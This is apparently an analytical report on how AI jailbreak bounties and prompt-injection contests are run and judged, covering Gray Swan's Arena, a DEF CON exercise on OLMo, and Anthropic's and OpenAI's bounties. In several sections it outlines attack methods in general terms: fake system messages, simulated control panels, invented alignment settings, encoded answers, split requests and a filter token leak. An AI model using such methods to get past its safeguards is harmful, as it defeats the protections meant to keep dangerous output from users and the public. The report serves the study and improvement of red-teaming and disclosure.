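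These errors distort results most for the most resistant models. If judges wrongly accept one failed attempt in 200, and the true success rate is 0.5%, about half of the accepted attacks will be false. If the true success rate is 8.5%, only about 5% will be false. The Arena limited this risk by using the program in 39 of its 41 scenarios. In most of those, an attack that fooled the language model still failed unless the agent had also taken the harmful action.

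In principle, participants could also try to raise their score by having the agent write something meant to influence the judge. Gray Swan removed the injected text from what the judge read, so participants couldn't address the judge directly. But the judge still read the agent's messages to the user, and many participants dictated what those messages said. Dziemian and colleagues don't report that anyone tried to influence the judge this way.

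Another shortcut is for participants to write the harmful material themselves and have the model repeat it. In the 2025 challenge, Gray Swan required the model to generate most of the harmful content. Without such a rule, the contest could pay participants for getting a model to copy text they wrote.

Appeals can correct wrong rejections, but participants have no reason to challenge a wrong acceptance of their own attacks. Their rivals would have a reason, since an undeserved break lowers their share of the pool, but the rules kept all submissions private until 30 days after the contest. The human reviews therefore tended to raise the number of accepted attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* later applied a stricter AI judge before choosing attacks for its benchmark, so an attack could win money and still not qualify for the benchmark.

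The payment rule determines who loses money when judges wrongly accept an attack. In a traditional bug bounty, the company pays for each accepted attack, so it has a reason to be strict and researchers have a reason to distrust its decisions. In a prize-pool bounty, the sponsor pays the same total whatever the judges decide, so a wrongly accepted attack reduces the other participants' payouts.

### Winning attacks that fail the second time

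In a contest, an attack usually has to work only once. A participant in the Arena could keep trying until an attack worked and then submit that result. Dziemian and colleagues later tested how well 2,679 successful attacks worked on other models, and also reran each attack on the model it had originally broken.

Many attacks failed when repeated on the model they had originally succeeded against, but at least half of those on the Claude and GPT models worked again. Repeat success rates were similar for less resistant models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is some evidence that successes against the most resistant models were not mostly luck, since flukes would have been much harder to repeat.

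A rerun rate of 50% can come from a mix of reliable and unreliable attacks, rather than from attacks that each work half the time. Suppose participants try 100 attacks once each. Ten work 90% of the time and the other 90 work 10% of the time. On average, nine of each kind will succeed, giving 18 winners. If the organiser reruns all 18, about nine will work again, about eight of them from the reliable group.

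The contest would pay for all 18 winning attacks. A bug bounty with a 50% rule would accept only the nine reliable ones, given enough runs. Both results could be useful. The contest would show that many different attacks can sometimes work, and the bounty would identify those that a criminal could depend on.

Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that judging an attack on one run can be unreliable. They recommend testing each attack repeatedly for more stable results, but considered this impractical with so many attempts. An alternative would be to rerun only the 8,648 accepted attacks. Ten runs of each would have required about 86,000 runs, less than a third of the number of attempts in the contest.

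### A flaw that no single answer can prove

Sometimes the finding is a pattern across many answers. In August 2024, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted an exercise on OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024), 495 people submitted 200 reports over two days and earned $7,400 from a $10,000 pool.

Participants had to show that the model didn't perform as its documentation claimed, and the organisers had deliberately filled that documentation with unachievable claims. A panel, mainly from the Allen Institute and the UL Research Institutes, judged whether each reported problem was significant, whether the evidence supported it, and whether the behaviour was inconsistent with the documentation.

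The panel sent most reports back at the first stage of review because the flaws they reported were insignificant. The most common problem was a participant demonstrating a known kind of failure once, without showing that it was systematic. A single demonstration is often enough to establish a software vulnerability, but a model that fails occasionally may be performing as documented.

Suppose the documentation claims that a filter stops 95% of harmful requests. One request getting through doesn't disprove the claim, which allows for one in 20. If eight out of 20 requests in some category get through, the claim is almost certainly wrong for that category, because a filter that stopped 95% of them would let that many through only about three times in a million.

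But the participant also has to report what else she tested. If she tried 20 requests in each of 100 categories, and the filter worked as claimed in all of them, she could still expect one or two categories with at least four failures. Reporting only those would make the filter look much worse than it is. The organisers recorded every prompt and answer, so the panel could check for this. Spot checks showed that the argument in several reports didn't match the data.

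Under its 50% rule, OpenAI checks whether the same attack works repeatedly, while the OLMo panel checked whether the same weakness appeared across many inputs. If a developer claims that its filter misses 1% of dangerous requests, but it misses 8% in one language, the panel could consider that a serious finding even if no individual request gets through half the time.

During the first day, the panel began offering $50 for an interesting single prompt, alongside $500 for a systematic flaw, so that participants wouldn't give up. They responded with many individual jailbreaks. At the end of the day, the panel stopped paying $50 for these and required jailbreakers to demonstrate a more general failure. This supports the financial argument for keeping jailbreaks out of an open-ended bounty.

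The small payments had a benefit. One security engineer first submitted single jailbreaks and was frustrated when the panel rejected them. He earned some rewards of $50, learned to document systematic failures, and finished with $2,350, almost a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues think he wouldn't have persisted without the early rewards. They recommend that companies focus on systematic flaws but keep a limited way to recognise single examples.

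It wasn't always clear which part of the system had failed. OLMo worked with a separate filter called WildGuard. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system gave OLMo extra instructions to refuse, but OLMo could still comply. This made jailbreaks easier than the panel had expected. Participants couldn't see this setup, so they could have blamed the model or the filter for a fault in the connection between them.

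Harm was also hard to judge. Some answers were harmful only if the user had bad intentions, and some were illegal or taboo in one culture but acceptable in another. The panel consulted legal experts about some reports and had to work out whether certain chemical formulas were dangerous. A company whose model serves a wider range of users would probably need more kinds of expertise.

One participant with a background in policy research noticed that OLMo's documentation could be read as endorsing its use for legal advice, and showed that the model readily gave such advice, some of it wrong or invented. The panel accepted the finding and changed the documentation to rule out legal advice. The model stayed the same, but the same bad advice would no longer have counted as a violation.

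## Duplicates, repair and disclosure after a finding

Once reviewers have accepted two attacks, someone has to decide whether they are two findings or one. In software, the answer usually depends on the cause. Suppose three pages of a shop's website show customers other people's orders because they all use the same faulty function, and three researchers each report a different page. Fixing the function repairs all three pages, so the shop has one flaw and two duplicate reports. According to Wang and colleagues, Google's reviewers treat bugs as duplicates if they trace them to the same underlying problem. One report can also contain several bugs, though most reports contain none.

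A language model has no faulty function to identify. Training data shapes its behaviour more than a programmer's logic does, which, as CSET notes, often makes its vulnerabilities harder to identify precisely. One possible test is to count two attacks as the same flaw if one repair would stop both, but the result then depends on which repair is chosen. For example, an attacker might use fake system messages to make an agent delete a file and, separately, send an email. A filter that detects fake system messages would stop both attacks. Removing the agent's permission to delete files would stop the first attack, and any other that ends in a deletion, but not the second.

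Contest organisers mostly avoid this problem by counting something simpler. The 2025 Agent Red-Teaming Challenge allowed one score per model and behaviour, but a person could still use the same method every time. Gray Swan was stricter about over-refusals, which had to be "meaningfully distinct from each other" whatever the model or behaviour. For the statistics from its Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the researchers removed an attack as a duplicate only if its text exactly matched an earlier attack on the same model and behaviour, so an attack that differed by a comma counted as new.

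A jailbreak bounty has to be stricter about duplicates, because the company pays for each extra finding. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each "novel, universal jailbreak" that reveals detailed biological information. The terms don't define "novel", and Anthropic grades submissions with an internal rubric, so a participant who rewords a known method can't tell in advance whether it will count as a new jailbreak.

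### Sixty-three attacks or one?

Dziemian and colleagues searched the Arena's successful attacks for near-copies. They converted each attack into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, then linked any two attacks whose lists had a cosine similarity above 0.8. The cosine similarity of two lists *a* and *b* is *a*·*b*/(|*a*||*b*|). It equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction and is near 0 when they have little in common. The researchers counted a group of linked attacks as a family if it covered at least three scenarios.

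| Method | Attacks | Behaviours | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pretend simulation with a fake control panel | 63 | 21 | 9 | 1 |
| A formal document that claims to replace the usual rules | 11 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Formatting that makes planted rules look important | 18 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Invented "alignment" settings | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Harmless material followed by an injection | 19 | 3 | 9 | 9 |

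One person wrote all 63 attacks in the largest family, and three others each wrote one of the next three families. The attacks in a family differed by as little as a sentence or a few words. Under the 2025 challenge's rules, with shares worth $5 per break, the largest family could have earned its author up to $315, or $5 if the organiser had counted it as one finding.

Neither sum seems right. Gray Swan learned from the repeats that the method worked on about half of the Arena's behaviours and most of its models, which is much more worrying than one success. But once the organiser has the first attack, a program could insert the other targets and run the attack on every model, so there is little reason to pay a person for that. One compromise would be to pay a full share for the first attack in a family and a tenth of a share for each of the rest. The 63 attacks would then earn 7.2 shares.

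Any such rule needs a way to define a family, and participants would learn to get around it. If the organiser used a similarity score, participants could reword an attack until it fell below the threshold. The grouping is also somewhat arbitrary, because two attacks can belong to the same family if both resemble a third, even if they don't much resemble each other. Attacks with quite different wording may also exploit the same weakness, which a comparison of texts would miss.

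### Attacks on strong models work on weaker ones

Paying the same for every break also fails to account for how well an attack works on other models. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks across the contest's 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the others. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on other vulnerable models, but only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5. Attacks that had broken the GPT-5 models or Grok 4 were in between, succeeding more than 10% of the time on every other model except Opus 4.5, where the rate was 1% to 5%.

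The researchers suggest that an attack can overcome strong safety training only if it exploits a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions. Two other explanations could account for part of the pattern. The 44 attacks come only from scenarios in which Opus 4.5 failed at least once, and those scenarios may be easier to attack on any model. Participants could also develop an attack on a weak model and then adapt it for a stronger one, so that it works on both.

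A sponsor learns more from a break of Opus 4.5 than from a break of a weak model, but a flat rate per break encourages attackers to target weak models. At the Arena's success rates and $5 per break, an attempt on Gemini 2.5 Pro would earn about 43 cents on average, and an attempt on Opus 4.5 about 2.5 cents. The models' names were hidden, but participants would soon notice which ones were easier to break. A limit of one score per model and behaviour pushes people towards harder models only after they have used up the easy ones.

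The sponsor could instead give each model its own pool. With $1,000 per model, each of the roughly 60 breaks of Opus 4.5 would have earned about $17, and each of the roughly 1,670 breaks of Gemini 2.5 Pro about 60 cents. Code4rena's formula for software contests similarly pays more for flaws that few people find.

### Do findings run out?

New bounty programmes tend to receive many reports in their first weeks and fewer later. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne, using data up to February 2016. The rate of rewarded discoveries fell roughly as 1/*t*⁰·⁴, where *t* is the time since launch. A typical programme would therefore have about 40% as many rewarded discoveries in week 10 as in week 1, and about 16% as many in week 100. The total would keep growing, roughly as *t*⁰·⁶. There were exceptions,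 such as Twitter's programme, where the rate stayed almost constant.

Maillart and colleagues explain the decline partly by what an individual hunter can expect to earn. In their model, the expected payoff at her *k*th bug is:

*Uₖ* = *Pₖ* × *Rₖ*

Within one programme, the cumulative reward *Rₖ* grew as *k*¹·⁴⁰, but the probability *Pₖ* of finding a *k*th bug fell as *k*⁻¹·⁸⁵, so the expected payoff fell as *k*⁻⁰·⁴⁵. By the tenth bug, it was about 35% of its value at the first. Across all programmes, the expected payoff rose slowly, as *k*⁰·¹⁹. A hunter therefore does better by moving to new programmes than by staying with an old one, although these figures leave out the cost of searching, which the researchers couldn't observe.

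Hunters did seem to move to new programmes. In the study's simplest regression, each programme that opened in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme. Older programmes lost less than younger ones, although the researchers had expected them to lose the most. Doubling the number of hunters in a programme was associated with slightly more than twice as many bugs (2¹·¹⁰, or about 2.14). The researchers conclude that each hunter has a particular set of skills and soon finds most of the bugs those skills can reveal, so a company should keep recruiting new hunters.

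In the Arena, by contrast, the number of breaks rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. The two studies measured different things, so the difference in results doesn't show that software runs short of flaws while models don't. Maillart and colleagues counted discoveries over time, so their curve would fall if hunters lost interest, even if bugs were as easy to find as before. The Arena's curve shows breaks per attempt, which a loss of interest wouldn't affect.

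The targets also differed. A software company pays for a bug once and then normally repairs it, so the hunter has to find another. As far as the Arena paper shows, the models stayed the same throughout the contest, and participants could keep using whatever worked. If they knew five methods that each succeeded in 3% of attempts, they would make about 30 breaks in 1,000 attempts and 3,000 in 100,000. The graph would be a straight line even if nobody found a sixth method.

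There is some evidence of this kind of reuse. Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro and two other models at a faster rate between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because they had found an effective strategy and were reusing it. Sharp increases in breaks of Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 coincided with the discovery of templates that worked on many models.

To check whether attack methods are running out, an organiser could group breaks into families of attacks and count the families. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, gives the probability that the next break will belong to a new family. It is the number of families seen exactly once, divided by the total number of breaks. If 40 of 1,000 breaks resembled no other, the probability would be about 4%. If the probability fell close to zero while the number of breaks kept rising, participants would be reusing known methods.

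### What a repair changes

A developer can retrain a model on successful attacks, paired with the responses it should have given. This makes similar attacks less likely to work, but it doesn't remove a specific fault, so a variation may still succeed. Arena participants also broke Meta's SecAlign 70B, which comes from research on training models to resist prompt injection. Retraining can also make a model refuse harmless requests that look like attacks.

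A filter is a separate program, often another model, that checks what goes into a model or what comes out. People disagree about how easily filters can stop jailbreaks. Google has said that such problems require "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026), Barton-Cooper and Gleave, both experienced in finding jailbreaks, reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from only a few examples. Both claims could be true, since blocking a known class is easier than making sure nobody can invent another. Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which adaptive attacks easily defeated defences previously reported to have a 0% attack success rate.

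The third option, which Dziemian and colleagues recommend, is to restrict agents' abilities and keep untrusted text from controlling their actions. If an agent has no access to a bank account, no wording can make it transfer money. This comes closest to an ordinary software repair, because it works even against attacks nobody has thought of yet. But a developer can't remove an ability that the agent needs for its job. An email assistant must be able to mark messages as read, and in one Arena scenario an attacker used this ability to hide a message about a contract deadline. The developer could make the agent ask before each action, but the user would then do much of the work.

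Sometimes people disagree about whether a finding needs a repair. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that an alleged jailbreak led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 a few days after its launch. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the evidence was that the model had identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

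The comparison is sensible because blocking an answer in one model does little good if weaker models will give it. But Anthropic had an interest in the result. It reviewed the report with the government and partners including Amazon, which provides some check on its judgement.

### Did contest data improve later models?

The Arena's reruns included Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the contest. The attacks succeeded 16% of the time against it and 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. This difference may overstate the improvement, because some of the attacks were included for having already worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro, while none were chosen for working against Gemini 3 Pro. People attacking Gemini 3 Pro directly might have found others that worked.

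The paper also doesn't show that the contest caused the improvement. It names OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta among the companies that helped design the scenarios, but not Google, and it doesn't connect Gemini 3 Pro's training with the Arena's attacks. The cause is also unclear for Anthropic's newer models, whose lower attack success rates could come from contest data, automated attacks, other training or all of these.

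A developer could settle the question by training two copies of a model that differ only in whether their training includes the contest's attacks. New participants would then attack both without knowing which is which. Rerunning the old attacks wouldn't be enough, because one copy would have trained on them.

### Who learns of a finding?

In software, someone who finds a flaw usually tells the company privately, gives it a limited time to fix the flaw and then publishes. Since 1988, CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has helped researchers and companies do this, including when one flaw affects several companies' products. Anthropic follows a similar practice when it finds flaws in other people's software. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* sets a target of sharing details after 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for others, or after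 the release of a patch.

Programmes for attacks on AI models differ much more in what they allow.

| Programme | Who receives the attacks | What participants may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's biology bounty | Anthropic, which may share or publish them | Nothing about a jailbreak without permission, even after a repair |
| OpenAI's biology bounty | OpenAI | Nothing about their findings, under a confidentiality agreement |
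| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme for Fable 5 | Anthropic, plus any other affected company the finder tells | Their findings, once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic |
| Agent Red-Teaming Challenge (2025) | Gray Swan, which ran it to help the sponsoring labs and the UK's AI Security Institute | Their attacks, from 30 days after the contest |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | AI companies in part, and the UK and US government institutes in full | Not specified in the paper |
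| LLMail-Inject | Everyone | The organisers published the attacks themselves |

The cyber programme pays nothing, while the two biology bounties pay tens of thousands of dollars. The biology bounties therefore pay finders to stay silent as well as to report what they find. A company that hires a red team can require the same silence in an employment contract.

Contests, by contrast, need secrecy because anyone who saw a working jailbreak could copy it and take part of the prize pool. Gray Swan therefore normally forbids participants to share jailbreaks until it has awarded all the prizes. After that, only the danger of the attacks can justify keeping them secret.

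Abdelnabi and colleagues, who organised the LLMail-Inject contest, published its code and all 208,095 different submissions from 839 people, so any researcher can test a defence on them. Gray Swan was more cautious and published the Arena's testing software but only 95 of the attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen and failed on every closed model. It will test a model on the full benchmark on request. Because the 95 attacks don't work on the leading commercial models, they are relatively safe to publish but of little use to anyone trying to improve those models.

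Under Gray Swan's sharing arrangements, each partner company received only the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones. OpenAI would therefore not automatically have received the attacks that broke Opus 4.5, although these worked very well on other companies' models in the reruns. The two government institutes received the full set and could in principle warn everyone affected.

### Secrecy and its costs

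The best argument for secrecy is that publishing a jailbreak before a company can block it would help criminals. This danger can last longer for models than for software. A software patch usually closes the flaw on every computer that installs it, but people may be able to adapt a published jailbreak to get past the repair. The jailbreak may also work on other companies' models, or on an open-weight model that people have already downloaded and nobody can recall. These points are most persuasive for biological weapons, where one success could be disastrous.

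Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that early publication is dangerous but think the current agreements go too far. A participant may be unable to tell a government about a jailbreak, or to warn a second company that it also works on that company's model. The company that receives the report also grades its severity and has a reason to understate it. Since outsiders don't see the findings, they can't tell how often safeguards fail or how quickly companies respond. Some researchers may refuse to take part and post their jailbreaks on social media instead.

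Those who avoid the bounties have few alternatives. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Smaller companies are often no easier to reach. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% had no disclosure channel and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

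*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, whose forms ranged from seven fields to 53. Organisations that receive a report don't normally pass it on, so someone whose jailbreak works on five companies' models has to contact all five. The researchers built a tool that can send one report to several companies and coordinators. It is still at an early stage and, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026), delivers reports to only a few organisations so far. CERT/CC plans to connect the tool to its own process, which would let CERT/CC notify every affected company and assign the flaw a standard identification number, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*.

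Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a permanent clearinghouse along these lines. It would check researchers' identities, grade jailbreaks by a common standard and notify affected companies and governments at the same time. Researchers could publish their work after a limited period of secrecy. In the meantime, they want confidentiality agreements to cover harmful outputs and full prompts but to allow a general description after a repair or a fixed period. This is a reasonable compromise, since other developers can often learn from a description of the method without seeing the exact prompt. It would be harder to apply to a method so simple that a general description is enough to reproduce it.

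The clearinghouse would also publish how long each company took to fix its jailbreaks. A software fix can be dated to the release of a patch, but for a model the clearinghouse would first have to decide what counts as fixed. If a company only had to block the submitted text, it could report a quick repair while 62 near-copies still worked. A better test would rerun the submitted text and all its near-copies several times, and on other companies' models too.

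## What an unclaimed prize shows

When a company offers a prize for a universal jailbreak and nobody wins, whether that shows its model is safe depends on what a winner had to do and how many capable people seriously tried. Anthropic has had such a prize go unwon more than once, and OpenAI may have too.

### One method for every question

In this kind of bounty, the sponsor chooses a fixed set of forbidden questions, so far between five and ten. To win the top reward, a participant must find one method that makes the model answer all of them in detail. Sharma, Tong and colleagues argue in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that an amateur trying to make a weapon needs reliable help with nearly every step, because she can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. In a simplified version of their calculation, someone who gets a full answer 60% of the time has a 0.6% chance of getting through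 ten steps (0.6¹⁰). Partial answers and second attempts would improve her chances.

To grade the answers, Anthropic first asks a model without safeguards the same questions. A language model turns the results into a checklist of key facts, then counts how many appear in a participant's answer. In the first test, an answer passed if it scored at least half the average score of answers from the model without safeguards.

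Anthropic also vetted participants, inviting 405 of about 800 applicants for the first test. It used an older model, Claude 3 Opus, to grade most applicants from 1 to 5 on effort, skill and ethics.

### The filters under attack

Anthropic's bounties test a set of filters called Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic first writes a list of permitted and forbidden topics, called the "constitution". It permits recipes for mustard, for example, but forbids recipes for mustard gas. A language model writes many example requests and answers of both kinds, and Anthropic trains the filters on them. In the first version, one filter checked the user's request, and another checked the answer as the model wrote it and could stop it partway.

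Anthropic tested an improved version on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. The filters cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and made the model about 24% more expensive to run.

A filter that reads only the answer can miss harmful information written in a code that the user and model have agreed on. Testers exploited this weakness, and also broke forbidden requests into pieces and scattered them through harmless text. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe three successive responses:

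- An "exchange classifier" reads the answer together with the request. It cost about 50% more to run than the two separate filters.
- A two-stage system saves money by screening everything with a cheaper filter, which passes only suspicious conversations to a better one.
- The latest system replaces the cheap filter with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the model has already computed while writing. About 5.5% of traffic goes on to a second stage, which combines the probe's score with a separate filter's.

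The latest system refuses about 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Its filters cost about 3.5% as much to run as the two separate ones.

Disguising a request can also make the model less competent. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two such attacks on Claude Opus 4, its score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. Some jailbreaks will therefore produce detailed but wrong answers.

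### Anthropic's first test

Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, published in summer 2024, offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The program used ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Of the people Anthropic invited, 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and had at least three blocked by the filters. Sharma and colleagues used activity logs and a survey of 69 participants to estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), so Anthropic's usual figure of "over 3,000" hours is cautious.

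No participant earned the top reward. The researchers kept 85 reports after discarding those that were invalid, off topic or replaced by later versions. Nine reports answered more than six questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. When the researchers required full detail, no report answered more than five. Anthropic still paid $95,000, nearly all of it for partial successes.

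The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, which made it too strict for everyday use. The test therefore showed that strong filters could stop most attacks, but not that a product could do so and remain usable.

One report did seem to answer all ten questions. The researchers traced it to a programming mistake that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (words or word fragments) after the output filter had detected harmful content. They didn't count it as a universal jailbreak, which is fair in a test of the filters, but the answers would be just as useful to a criminal whichever part of the system had failed.

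### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could attack a filtered version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The demonstration had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of effort. Its chart also shows 339 people passing the first level, so the count may exclude anyone who failed it.

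On the third day, Anthropic added a $10,000 prize for the first participant to pass every level and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. No one passed every level in the first five days, but four individuals or teams did in the last two days. A team of two had a universal jailbreak, and another participant had one that Anthropic considered borderline. The other two combined several jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic decided to reward all four and paid them a total of $55,000.

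The winners succeeded soon after Anthropic offered money, but by then they had also had several days to practise, so it is hard to tell whether the money helped. It is also hard to tell whether an open crowd did better than a vetted one, because Anthropic had narrowed the subject to chemical weapons and the demonstration's filters may have been less strict than the prototype that refused 44% of traffic.

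The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, while a criminal would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, though it could normally repair weaknesses and investigate people who repeatedly triggered the filters.

### The next generation

In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) raised the maximum reward to $25,000 for an updated system guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It then moved participants to Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues report results for four systems, each tested with eight questions. They define a high-risk vulnerability as a method that gets answers to more than five of the eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

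| System | Model it guarded | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks found by bounty participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage system | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | None |
| Probe and filter | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | None |

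The latest system withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attack. Its rate of 0.005 high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attempts was the lowest of the four, but one success is too few for a firm comparison. If the latest system had been as weak as the oldest, 198,000 attempts would have produced an average of 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities. There would have been about a 12% chance of one or none, and about a 32% chance of no universal jailbreak. These chances are calculated as if the attempts were independent, and would be higher if people repeated failed methods.

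Anthropic also changed the bounty's rules for the last two systems. It raised the maximum reward to $35,000, reduced the rewards for methods that answered fewer questions, and replaced four of the questions. Someone whose method answered six questions then had less reason to report it, so participants could have reported fewer high-risk vulnerabilities even if the filters were no better. But Anthropic also gave participants the old questions with their rubrics, which should have helped them.

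The two-stage system shows the risk of relying on an unclaimed prize. Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak, but experts working outside the bounty found some, which took substantial effort and automated tools. Bounty participants have made only about a third as many attempts on the latest system.

Anthropic's standing biology programme also pays up to $35,000 under its March 2026 terms, depending on how detailed and accurate the answers are. Participants get free access to a copy of the most advanced model with its current filters and can report a jailbreak at any time. Anthropic also uses the programme to check whether its monitoring detects participants' attacks.

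### OpenAI's rounds

OpenAI's bio bug bounties started in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent and ten questions about biology and chemistry (*Agent bio bug bounty*, 2025). The September bounty, for GPT‑5, also had ten questions. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first participant to get the model to answer all ten with one prompt, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several (*GPT‑5 bio bug bounty*, 2025). The winning prompt had to work in a fresh chat without triggering OpenAI's moderation.

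OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the $25,000 prize but cut the questions to five. It covered only GPT-5.5 in the desktop version of Codex. Testing began on 28 April, according to Cyber Security News (2026). In July, OpenAI replaced the dated rounds with the ongoing private programme and its $50,000 reward.

If the questions are equally hard, a list of five is easier to complete than a list of ten. A jailbreak that works on each question 90% of the time, independently, would get answers to all five questions 59% of the time, but to all ten only 35% of the time. OpenAI therefore made the prize easier to win as well as larger, unless the new questions were harder or GPT-5.5 was more resistant.

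OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the results of any round. Its announcements don't mention a winner or give the number of participants, hours or attempts. On 9 July, with less than three weeks of GPT-5.5 testing left, OpenAI doubled the reward for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. This suggests that nobody had yet won the GPT-5.5 prize for the first universal jailbreak.

In its safety report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says the model is much more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. It bases this claim on offline tests and a programme of internal and external testing, but it isn't clear how much the biology bounty contributed.

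### How much should silence count?

Suppose a company believes there is a 90% chance that a universal jailbreak exists, and then nobody claims the prize. If no jailbreak exists, silence is certain, assuming the judges make no mistakes. If one does exist, and each of *n* people independently has a probability *q* of claiming the prize, the chance of silence is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives:

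*P*(jailbreak exists, given silence) = 0.9(1 − *q*)ⁿ / [0.9(1 − *q*)ⁿ + 0.1]

The table applies this to the 183 people in Anthropic's first test. The starting belief of 90% and the values of *q* are invented.

| Each person's chance of claiming the prize (*q*) | Chance that all 183 fail | Probability that a jailbreak exists, after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 83% | 0.88 |
| 1% | 16% | 0.59 |
| 2% | 2.5% | 0.18 |
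| 5% | 0.01% | Under 0.001 |

An unclaimed prize almost proves that the system is safe if each participant had a 5% chance of finding any universal jailbreak that exists, but it tells the company very little if that chance was 0.1%. In Anthropic's public demonstration, one of about 339 entrants found a universal jailbreak, a rate of 0.3%. If participants in the first test had the same chance, their failure to find one would lower the probability that one exists only from 0.9 to 0.84.

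The evidence would be even weaker if participants used the same techniques. If the 183 participants were equivalent to only 30 independent searchers, the probability would be 0.87 for a *q* of 1%.

In practice the company doesn't know *q*. Suppose it considers 0.1% and 1% equally likely. An unclaimed prize then lowers the probability that a jailbreak exists to about 82%. If one exists, the probability that *q* is 0.1% rises from 50% to 84%. An unclaimed prize can therefore be better evidence that any jailbreak is hard to find than that none exists.

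Making a system difficult to break may still be valuable to the company, since most criminals will give up on a difficult target. But if 183 people working independently all fail, each person's chance of success could be as high as 1.6%, using a 95% confidence limit. At that rate, about 16 of a thousand equally skilled criminals would succeed, and the first could share the method with the rest.

### Other reasons for silence

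To claim the prize, a person has to search seriously, find a jailbreak, report it and satisfy the judges. Suppose half the participants search seriously, 4% of those find a universal jailbreak, and half of the finders report it. Even with perfect judges, *q* would be only 1%. The company would learn much less from an unclaimed prize than it would if *q* were 4%, the success rate of serious searchers.

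Participants may not have spent long enough. The 183 people in the first test averaged about 26 hours each. In the later tests, people who found universal jailbreaks in the older system reported an average of 27 hours, and the one person who broke the exchange classifier reported 100. If a few enthusiasts did most of the work in the first test, as they did in Gray Swan's Arena, most participants worked far fewer hours than either figure. Anthropic also paid little for skilled work, about $20 per estimated hour excluding survey payments.

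Entry rules and confidentiality agreements can keep out some of the people most likely to succeed. Vetting applicants for ethics also makes the participants less like the people the company worries about.

Some attackers may prefer to spend their time on better-paid work. Pogorelec reports that OpenAI's conventional bounty pays up to $172,000, more than three times its biology reward. The two require somewhat different skills, but someone capable of both might try the conventional one first.

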